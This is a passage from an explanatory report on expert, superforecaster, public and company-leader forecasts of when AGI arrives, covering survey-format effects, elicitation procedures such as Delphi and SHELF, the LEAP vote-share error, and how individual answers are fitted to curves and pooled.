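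Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 among people attending three conferences, one of them devoted to human-level AI. Those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. Across all three, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people were paid to do at the time, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could do 99% of them.

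Dismissing AGI researchers' dates because of how they chose their field would be a mistake, since they have probably thought about the question for longer than most conference authors. But an AGI conference would attract people who were simply enthusiastic as well as people who had studied AGI closely and concluded that it was near. Because people attend partly on the basis of their views on AGI, such a conference is a poor place to find out what AI researchers in general believe.

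### LEAP's experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts from several fields, including AI science, industry, economics and policy research. They may know more than machine-learning authors about how technologies spread and what governments do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys. People who agree to keep answering them are likely to be unusually interested in AI's future.

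Their median date is 2050, but they disagree a lot. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of LEAP's experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10%. Replacing a few members of such a panel could change its median considerably.

LEAP also includes superforecasters, whom organisers select for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They have practice in giving and revising probabilities, but most are generalists who depend on public information about AI. In LEAP's 2026 survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. These dates are earlier than one might expect, since good forecasters tend to be sceptical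 of dramatic change. In a 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues, for example, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

LEAP's surveys suggest that the superforecasters' views have changed recently. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted AI's impact in 2040 on a scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Among everyone who answered twice, including the public, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

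The public's expectations changed least over the same period, from 7.18 to 7.25. The institute did not publish a date for AGI from LEAP's public respondents, but their median for eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years after the experts'. In Walsh's survey of early 2017, the non-specialists instead gave an earlier date than the specialists. The median AI specialist gave 2061 as the year by which computers would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median robotics specialist gave 2065, and the median reader of an online article gave 2039.

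How the non-experts were recruited may explain much of this reversal. Walsh's 548 readers had opened an article online and then volunteered for a survey, which people who found AI exciting would be more likely to do. The questions also differed, and a member of the public may have a firm idea about robots taking jobs without knowing how long a software task takes. Neither result shows that the public as a whole expects AI earlier or later than experts do.

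### Prediction platforms

On a prediction platform, anyone can enter a forecast, and the site combines the forecasts and scores them as questions resolve. Nobody invites the participants, so there is no response rate. People who forecast AI for pleasure are likely to follow it closely, and perhaps to expect a lot from it. Scoring gives them a reason to be accurate, but they may wait years for feedback on a question about AGI.

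Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043 in 2023. The Metaculus figure can change whenever a user revises a forecast or a new user adds one, so it reflects news much faster than an annual survey. Changes in the figure are also hard to interpret, because a release that excites the public may bring in new forecasters as well as persuade existing ones.

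### AI companies and their leaders

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given some of the earliest dates for human-level AI, which Wladawsky-Berger places between 2026 and 2029. They made these predictions in speeches, interviews and essays, where they chose which event to predict and how to word the prediction. A leader who says that human-level AI could arrive by 2027 might mean that this is more likely than not, or only that there is a one-in-five chance worth preparing for. Their predictions therefore can't be combined into a median as survey answers can.

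The leaders also have money at stake. Their companies need enormous investment to build data centres, and investors will pay more for shares in a company they expect to automate most work within a few years. Predicting an early date can also help a company recruit researchers who want to be there when it happens, and persuade governments that the company deserves attention. But predictions of mass automation may also frighten the public and encourage regulation. On balance, an AI company probably has more to gain from predicting early dates than late ones.

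The leaders may still be sincere. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would be unlikely to found a company to build it, so the people in charge of such companies would tend to expect it soon even without a financial interest. They also see their companies' results before anyone else.

Employees share this mixture of knowledge, conviction and financial interest, and their views seem to differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Both groups expected AI to become steadily better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. Interviews with 25 people can't show whether the company researchers knew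 something the academics didn't or had joined companies because they already held that view. It would help to question researchers before they moved from a university to a company, and again a year later.

### AI safety leaders

People who work on preventing disasters from AI are a useful comparison with company leaders because they don't sell AI systems. Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their mean was 2034. If financial interest were the main reason for company leaders' early dates, one would expect this group to give much later dates.

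The summit's attendees were also a selected group, because people are more likely to devote their careers to AI risk if they think dangerous systems are coming soon, and organisers of such a summit invite prominent members of that community. The attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, whereas the medians for ESPAI's questions about similar outcomes from AI were 5% or 10%. Some attendees also work closely with AI company staff and read the same analyses, such as the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which give even earlier dates, so agreement between company leaders and safety leaders does not come from two independent groups.

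Short timelines have also spread to people further from the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Few security officials can judge a model's architecture, so their opinions probably reflect what AI companies and researchers have told them. Those opinions help predict how governments may act, but they add little evidence about when such systems will arrive.

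### Comparing the answers

The table gives each group's answer and the event it was forecasting. If a row has "none" in the last column, its answer may differ from another row's because of the definition or the method rather than the people asked.

| Group | Date of survey | Respondents | Event | Median or 50% year | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI conference authors | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | ESPAI's other HLMI dates |
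| ESPAI conference authors | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | ESPAI's other HLMI dates |
| ESPAI conference authors | 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 had this question | HLMI | 2047 | ESPAI's other HLMI dates |
| ESPAI conference authors | 2023 | 2,778, of whom 774 had this question | FAOL | 2116 | None |
| Conference authors in *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 524 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | None |
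| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 | Walsh's groups |
| Walsh's AI specialists | 2017 | 200 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2061 | Walsh's other groups; Müller and Bostrom |
| Walsh's robotics specialists | 2017 | 101 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2065 | Walsh's other groups; Müller and Bostrom |
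| Walsh's online readers | 2017 | 548 | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2039 | Walsh's other groups; Müller and Bostrom |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' conference attendees | 2018 | 157 usable answers | 99% of current paid tasks | 2068 | None |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | At least 264 together with superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | LEAP superforecasters |
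| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | At least 264 together with experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | LEAP experts |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | Varies | AGI | 2031 | Metaculus in 2023 (2039) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | AGI | 2033 | None |
| AI company leaders | Statements up to 2025 | A few individuals | Human-level AI | 2026–2029, not a median | None |

Comparing groups that were given the same definition gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents matters. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI conference group's date was ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' date. In Walsh's survey, readers and specialists were more than twenty years apart. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differed by only three years, even though their training is quite different. The gaps were largest where people's interest in AI influenced whether they took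 part.

The table also bears on what Sarma and colleagues call moving horizon bias, a tendency to predict AGI in roughly 15 to 25 years regardless of when the prediction is made. The evidence for this bias comes from a limited set of predictions. ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI was 24 years away, and LEAP's experts in 2026 also put AGI 24 years away, which fits the pattern. But ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 dates were 45 and 38 years away. Metaculus users and the safety leaders gave dates only six and seven years away, so their forecasts can be checked much sooner.

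## Putting the question to an expert

For one item in the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents read the definition of HLMI and then estimated when it would arrive. Half of them estimated how many years it would be until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34 years.

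### Two formats for one belief

The organisers call the first format fixed probabilities and the second fixed years. In both, experts give points on the same cumulative distribution. Ines, the invented forecaster whose median date was 2038, could answer in either format in December 2026 by reading numbers off her curve.

| Format | Question | Ines's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 3, 12 and 49 |
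| Fixed years | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | About 41%, 68% and 90% |

In the 2016 survey, the question format affected the answers to every question that asked for a prediction, and asking about fixed years consistently gave later dates than asking about fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues, who reported this result, call the two formats "logically equivalent" apart from the points they sample, so a curve drawn through either set of answers should have roughly the same median.

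In 2023 the two question formats produced dates for HLMI of roughly 2040 and 2057. That gap of about 17 years is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The formats can't explain that movement, because they had equal weight in both rounds. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later 2023 result, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

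Comparisons between surveys are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability format, which tends to give earlier dates. Some of the gap between their median of 2040 and ESPAI's median of 2061 three years later may therefore come from the question format rather than the respondents.

Nobody has established why the two formats produce different answers. Perhaps a respondent with no firm view gives cautious, middling probabilities when she sees a list of years. If she writes 30% for 20 years and 60% for 50 years, her curve reaches 50% after about 40 years. If asked instead how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance, she might write 20 because it is a round number, and she might hesitate to write 150 for a 90% chance. In both cases, she would be partly making up an opinion to fit the format.

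It is also unclear which format is more accurate. Psychologists who study forecasting mostly use fixed years, while earlier surveys of AI timelines used fixed probabilities. ESPAI's organisers average the two, which is reasonable without evidence favouring either, but it makes the well-known date of 2047 a compromise between two groups that gave quite different answers. The organisers have kept their questions almost unchanged from round to round, most recently in the survey reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

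The organisers give each respondent the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusing people, so no respondent learns that her answers would have been different in the other format. An interviewer could ask for answers in both formats, show her where they conflict and let her decide which she believes.

An interviewer could also notice when someone has misunderstood a question. AI Impacts looks for misunderstandings in advance by having test respondents talk aloud as they take the survey. From this testing, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Testing doesn't catch every problem. Another question in 2023 was how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding. Surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%, and the organisers suspect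 that some of them misread the question.

### Anchors, narrow ranges and split events

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

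Numbers on a survey form are more informative than numbers from a wheel, so they are harder to ignore. When LEAP's panellists forecast what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the form gave 2% as the recent level. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert forecast 18%. An expert who reached 18% by multiplying the current level by nine would have written 37% if the form had shown the newer figure, while one who had thought directly about how many people would use AI at work would still have written 18%. Every panellist saw the same baseline, so there is no way to tell how much it affected the forecasts. Leaving baselines out would be worse, since experts would then start from their own idea of the current level, which might be wrong.

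Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect, which AI Impacts discusses, when they asked about human extinction. Some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

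This result doesn't show that people who say 5% usually mean something tiny. AI Impacts notes that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%, and that many ESPAI respondents gave 10% or more. As far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't separate their effects. For timelines, the result matters mainly at the early end of the curve, where a forecaster may have to choose between 1% and 0.01% for next year. Few people who think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 would lower that to one in a million because they had read an example about lightning.

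Overconfidence makes the curve too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but more than 40% did. When the students tried again with new quantities after learning how badly they had done, around a fifth still fell outside. If AI researchers make the same mistake, the years they give for 10% and 90% are too close together, and very early and very late arrival are more likely than their answers imply. A good interviewer therefore asks for the extremes before the best guess, so that the best guess doesn't become an anchor. The interviewer also asks the expert to imagine that the event has fallen outside her range and to explain how that happened.

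Splitting an event into parts also changes the probability people give it. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who estimated the chance of a natural cause gave 58% on average. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. Naming particular causes seems to have reminded students of possibilities that those answering the general question overlooked or underweighted.

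A survey that listed several ways to build advanced AI and asked for the probability of each might similarly get a higher total than one that asked only whether AI would arrive. Splitting the event into steps that must all happen tends to have the opposite effect. If an expert gives each of five steps an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all five succeeding is only 33%. That figure may be too low because she underestimated how much success at one step improves the chances of the next, or forgot that developers could skip a step. But it could also be right, and her overall impression may have been more optimistic because she had never considered the steps. It is best to ask for both the overall probability and the probabilities of the steps, and have the expert reconcile them. The same applies to questions conditional on a particular technical route.

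### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Formal procedures for questioning experts are meant to reduce these errors and to let experts learn from one another without simply following the most senior person. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of the common procedures, in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and collects the answers privately. The facilitator then sends the experts a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons people gave but not their names. The experts may revise their answers, and those who remain far from the median explain why. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle. Anonymity lets experts change their minds without embarrassment and disagree with a famous colleague without knowing whose answer it is.

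Delphi usually brings answers closer together. In an early exercise that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output to a given level. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest in the last. The experts may have corrected one another's mistakes, or those who saw that they were far from the median may have felt they should move, so the narrower range is not evidence of greater accuracy. Someone who saw only the final round would badly underestimate how uncertain the experts had been.

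The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a small group of experts meets with a facilitator. For an AI timeline, the process might go as follows.

1. The facilitator gives everyone the same summary of the evidence, agrees on an exact definition of the event with them, and has them practise on quantities whose values she knows. Because AI might never reach the level, the group deals separately with the chance that it ever does.
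2. Each expert privately writes down the earliest and latest plausible years, say 2028 and 2110.
3. Each expert then chooses a median by finding the year that makes "before" and "after" equally good bets, say 2045. She divides the earlier half in the same way, which gives a lower quartile of perhaps 2036, and then the later half, which gives an upper quartile of perhaps 2065.
4. The facilitator shows all the answers as curves, and the experts discuss why they differ.
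5. The group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after seeing the individual answers and hearing the discussion.

In the last step, experts can keep their own views. One who still favours 2035 can accept that the impartial observer would give some weight to colleagues who argued for 2070. The observer can also give more weight to a well-supported argument than to a weak one, which a simple average can't do. But the procedure depends on the facilitator's skill, and a confident speaker can influence the group's idea of what is impartial.

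The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") does not require experts to agree. Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed it, largely for environmental questions. Each expert investigates the question alone and makes a private first estimate. The group then discusses the anonymised results, mainly to find out whether people have interpreted the question differently or know of different evidence. Afterwards, each expert makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, either with equal weights or with weights based on test questions, as in Roger Cooke's method.

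In IDEA, experts estimating a quantity such as a date give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Experiments have found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are asked for, say, an 80% range. The organisers then adjust the ranges to a common level. If an expert's best guess is 2045 and she is 60% sure of 2036 to 2066, a simple adjustment to 80% multiplies the distance from 2045 to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives 2033 to 2073.

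Forecasters have rarely applied these methods to AI dates. RAND used Delphi for this as early as 1964, when Theodore Gordon and Helmer reported the forecasts of a panel on automation. The panel's median forecast for when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was around 1990. Müller and Bostrom's survey and ESPAI each collected a single set of answers without discussion, and LEAP doesn't follow SHELF or IDEA either. The closest recent equivalent is the 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues, in which superforecasters and experts forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers over several months. The debate did little to narrow the two groups' disagreement about the risk of extinction from AI.

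LEAP asked its panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be in 2040. Much happened in AI between the two answers, so this was not a Delphi exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of panellists raised their forecast by more than one level on a ten-level scale, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. These individual changes largely cancelled out, so the average doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The share of experts who thought a "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice rose from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century".

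The main obstacle to using SHELF for AI timelines is the time it takes. Nobody could interview all 2,778 people who answered ESPAI in 2023, who each spent about 15 minutes on it. LEAP is a compromise. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations averaging 92 words, so readers can at least learn how they interpreted a question. A SHELF exercise with ten well-chosen researchers would not replace either survey, since ten people can't represent a profession, but it could show whether the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two formats remains once people have thought about both.

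### Rewarding honest answers about distant dates

ESPAI paid respondents about $50 for taking part, whatever they answered. Weather forecasters and people who bet on elections soon find out whether they were right, and lose reputation or money if they weren't. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 has almost no such incentive to be accurate. A promise of $100 for accuracy, payable in 24 years, would be worth only about $31 to her today at a discount rate of 5% a year. She might therefore answer carelessly, or give the date that best suits her public position.

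An organiser must also decide who will judge whether the event has happened. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 exercise, forecasters were asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median probability that he would do so by 2050 was 20.5%. The experts' median was 45.5%, though at most 15 of them answered. LEAP relies on a majority of its panel instead of one person. One member's change of mind is then less likely to affect the result, but somebody will have to keep a panel running until it can vote.

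A forecast of a vote is not quite a forecast of AGI, because the voters may be wrong. Let h be the chance that the panel votes yes if AGI exists, and f the chance that it votes yes if AGI doesn't:

P(vote) = P(AGI) × h + (1 − P(AGI)) × f

Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will vote yes before 2100, with h at 95% and f at 5%. Solving the equation gives her a probability of about 83% for AGI. The two numbers are close because she trusts the panel. If she thought the panel would be easily impressed and set f at 40%, her probability for AGI would be about 73%.

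Other methods score forecasts before the outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues tested in 2021, two groups forecast separately, and the organisers pay the members of each group for predicting the other group's median. If a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and has the same evidence as she does, her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. On questions that resolved, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy.

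The "Bayesian truth serum", which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, pays people partly for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose respondents choose between "AGI by 2040" and "later", and everyone predicts that 25% will choose 2040, but 40% do. Those who chose 2040 each score log(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47, while those who chose "later" score log(0.60 / 0.75), or about −0.22. Respondents also earn more for predicting the split accurately. The method assumes that a person treats her own opinion as some evidence of what others think. She will therefore expect her true opinion to be more common than others predict, so she expects to score highest by stating it.

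Both methods work less well when an expert knows something others don't. An employee who has seen an unreleased AI system might think AGI is two years away and be fairly sure the other group doesn't know about the system. Under reciprocal scoring, she would score higher by predicting that group's uninformed median than by revealing what she knows. Prelec's method handles this better in theory, but it needs many respondents with similar starting assumptions about the world, and people must trust a formula that few will check.

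People may also find it hard to judge what their colleagues think. In 2023 ESPAI asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", even though Grace and colleagues found that predicted dates varied widely.

Organisers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about events that will happen sooner. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's views on AI risk, and collected 75 questions. But an event that is easy to check may mean little. One LEAP survey asked when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline from 2024 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the Forecasting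 Research Institute called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of those who gave early dates didn't think the result would show much. Their written explanations mentioned the frozen baseline, the many questions on weather, sport and finance for which AI has better access to data, and the chance that one AI system would eventually pass by luck because several are tested every fortnight. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the explanations it quotes come from LEAP's own report. They show that a forecaster can honestly give an early date for a milestone and a late one for the ability it is supposed to measure.

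### When a share of votes became a probability

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that LEAP asked its panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario of AI progress at the end of 2030. The panellists were predicting the panel's choices, and did not give a probability of rapid progress. However, LEAP's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, and a 28% chance for the "slow" scenario. Readers compared the 23% with the predictions of AI company leaders.

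A share of votes is not a probability. If everyone expects a party to win 30% of the vote in a two-party election, it has almost no chance of winning, not a 30% chance. The error became harder to notice because the report described the question in two ways. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the main text presented the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, while a footnote presented them as probabilities that the panel would choose "rapid".

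titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, gives an example with only two outcomes, rapid and not rapid. A forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. If she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of error in either case, the answer would be about 28%. Both are higher than her probability of rapid progress, mainly because a slow world is much more likely in her view and gives the panel more opportunities to be wrong.

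Now suppose that the 90% and 20% are shares of the panel, as in the question LEAP actually asked. The forecaster expects one of these two results, and her best single answer depends on the scoring. If LEAP penalises the square of her error, she should give the average share, 36%. If it penalises the size of the error, she should give the median share, 20%. titotal says that LEAP used squared error, but doubts that many panellists worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

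To recover a forecaster's probability of rapid progress from an answer of 23%, a reader needs to know how she expected the panel to vote. Her probability is (v − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀), where v is her answer, s₁ is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and s₀ is the share she expects to choose it if progress isn't. The table shows how much the result depends on her opinion of the panel.

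| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The LEAP team accepted the criticism and reworded the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but it may not describe what people answered. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what the number should mean. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said that he had misread it. If the LEAP team confused the probability of a scenario with its share of votes, some of the experts and many members of the public probably did too. The published average may therefore mix the two, and rewording the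 report cannot separate them.

The team defended asking about the panel on the grounds that a count of votes gives a definite result, whereas nobody could score an answer to "will progress be rapid?" if people still disagreed about it in 2030. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also imagined a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say at least gets something other than his fixed opinion. titotal replied that readers still can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel if she gives only a single number. A forecaster who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect the panel to be united and accurate, or she may think the panellists will choose at random.

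Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems right for the finding that most experts expected slower progress than company leaders did, because other LEAP answers also support it. The 23% figure is of little use as evidence about when AI will arrive.

Critics raised two further problems with the question. Respondents had to choose the scenario that matched best, so a world with less progress than any of the three would still count as "slow". The probability that "slow" matches best is therefore not the probability that everything in the slow scenario happens. The slow scenario was also fairly ambitious, with robots in some homes able to make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. One critic suggested that presenting so much progress as the slow case could have raised respondents' expectations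 for the other scenarios. The organisers could test for this form of anchoring by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario.

titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, then for the probability that the panel will most often choose it, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if it did happen. Organisers could score the last two answers against the votes in 2030, and readers who wanted to know what the experts believed about AI could use the first.

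## Fitting curves to answers and combining them

The ESPAI organisers calculated the 50% date of 2047 for HLMI from 1,714 people's answers. Each person gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. Other reasonable ways of combining the same answers give different dates.

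### From three points to a curve

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data from the 2023 survey. Across all the milestones, they removed 555 answers in which the probability of arrival fell as time passed. If someone typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

The organisers needed curves because the raw answers did not all cover the same years. People in the fixed-probabilities format had named different years. People in the fixed-years format had given probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but at 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which the organisers kept for consistency. With a full curve for each person, they could read off everyone's probability for any year.

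The organisers chose the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. If t is the number of years after the survey, the probability of arrival by then is:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it rise to 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that make the curve pass as close as possible to her three points. Closeness here means a small sum of squared errors, where pᵢ is the probability she gave for time tᵢ:

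Σᵢ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points. Ines, the invented forecaster with a median of 2038, gave 10% within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 49. The closest gamma curve gives about 13%, 47% and 94% at those times, so her 10% chance of a wait longer than 49 years falls to about 6%.

A gamma curve also starts at zero on the day of the survey and always approaches 100%, so it can't represent Ines's 5% chance that AI never reaches the level, or anyone's belief that an event has already happened. This would be a serious fault for some questions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, AI researchers gave a mean probability of about 12% that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024. That survey's organisers looked for a continuous distribution that matched each respondent's points.

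Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found that most of ESPAI's gamma curves fitted acceptably but that more than 15% fitted extremely badly. In the worst cases, the curve passed through two of the points and missed the third completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns a 1-in-10 chance of a longer wait into 1 in 5,000. Squared error treats this as no worse than moving someone from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which penalises such errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

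−Σᵢ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, which is surprising given how badly some of the individual curves fit. The raw answers support this result. In the fixed-years format, the average probability of HLMI was 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% after about 35 years, and the fitted curves gave 34, so curve fitting seems to have moved the 50% date by about a year.

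### Averaging the curves

To combine n respondents, the organisers take the mean of their curves at each year:

F̄(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ Fⱼ(t)

The headline date is the year T at which F̄(T) = 50%. An average of people's probabilities is called a linear pool, and here everyone has the same weight. Using the pool is like choosing a respondent at random and adopting her curve. You would be uncertain about the date because she is uncertain and because you might have chosen someone else. The variance of the pooled curve is therefore the average variance within individual curves plus the variance between their means. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, each part makes up about half of the variation, so the pooled curve is wider than a typical panellist's own.

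Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would make the result depend mostly on a few answers of "never". The mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, a figure that fewer than 1% of respondents could produce by answering "never".

The median avoids this problem. Adamczewski takes the middle probability at each year, which gives the same curve as taking the middle year at each probability. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for this convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. The reanalysis pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, resampling the smaller FAOL group to give both equal weight, partly because reports of the survey often leave out FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the survey and found that seven reported a result for either question, six of them only for HLMI.

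| Answers | Curve | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's calculation gives 2110 for FAOL, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The 50% date in the bottom row is 26 years later than the usual HLMI date. Most of the difference must come from including the FAOL answers, because Adamczewski reports that the new method gives very similar 50% dates when it is applied to each question separately. In a rough check using the raw HLMI answers, switching from the mean to the median moves the HLMI date later by only about three to six years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the mean of the curves reached 50% after 17. In the fixed-years format,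 the median answer reached 50% at 40 years and the mean curve at 34.

The pooling rule matters more at the ends of the curve. The median gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. In the table, the 80% date is seven years earlier for the combined answers than for HLMI alone, even though the combination includes the much later FAOL answers. With the mean, a minority who expect the event extremely late, or never, can keep the curve below 80% for centuries, whereas the median does not depend on how late their dates are.

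### Three rules and one example

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 2%, 20% and 70% that AI will reach some level by 2040. The linear pool is 31% and the median is 20%. Many statisticians recommend another rule, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p / (1 − p), and the rule multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

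O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O)

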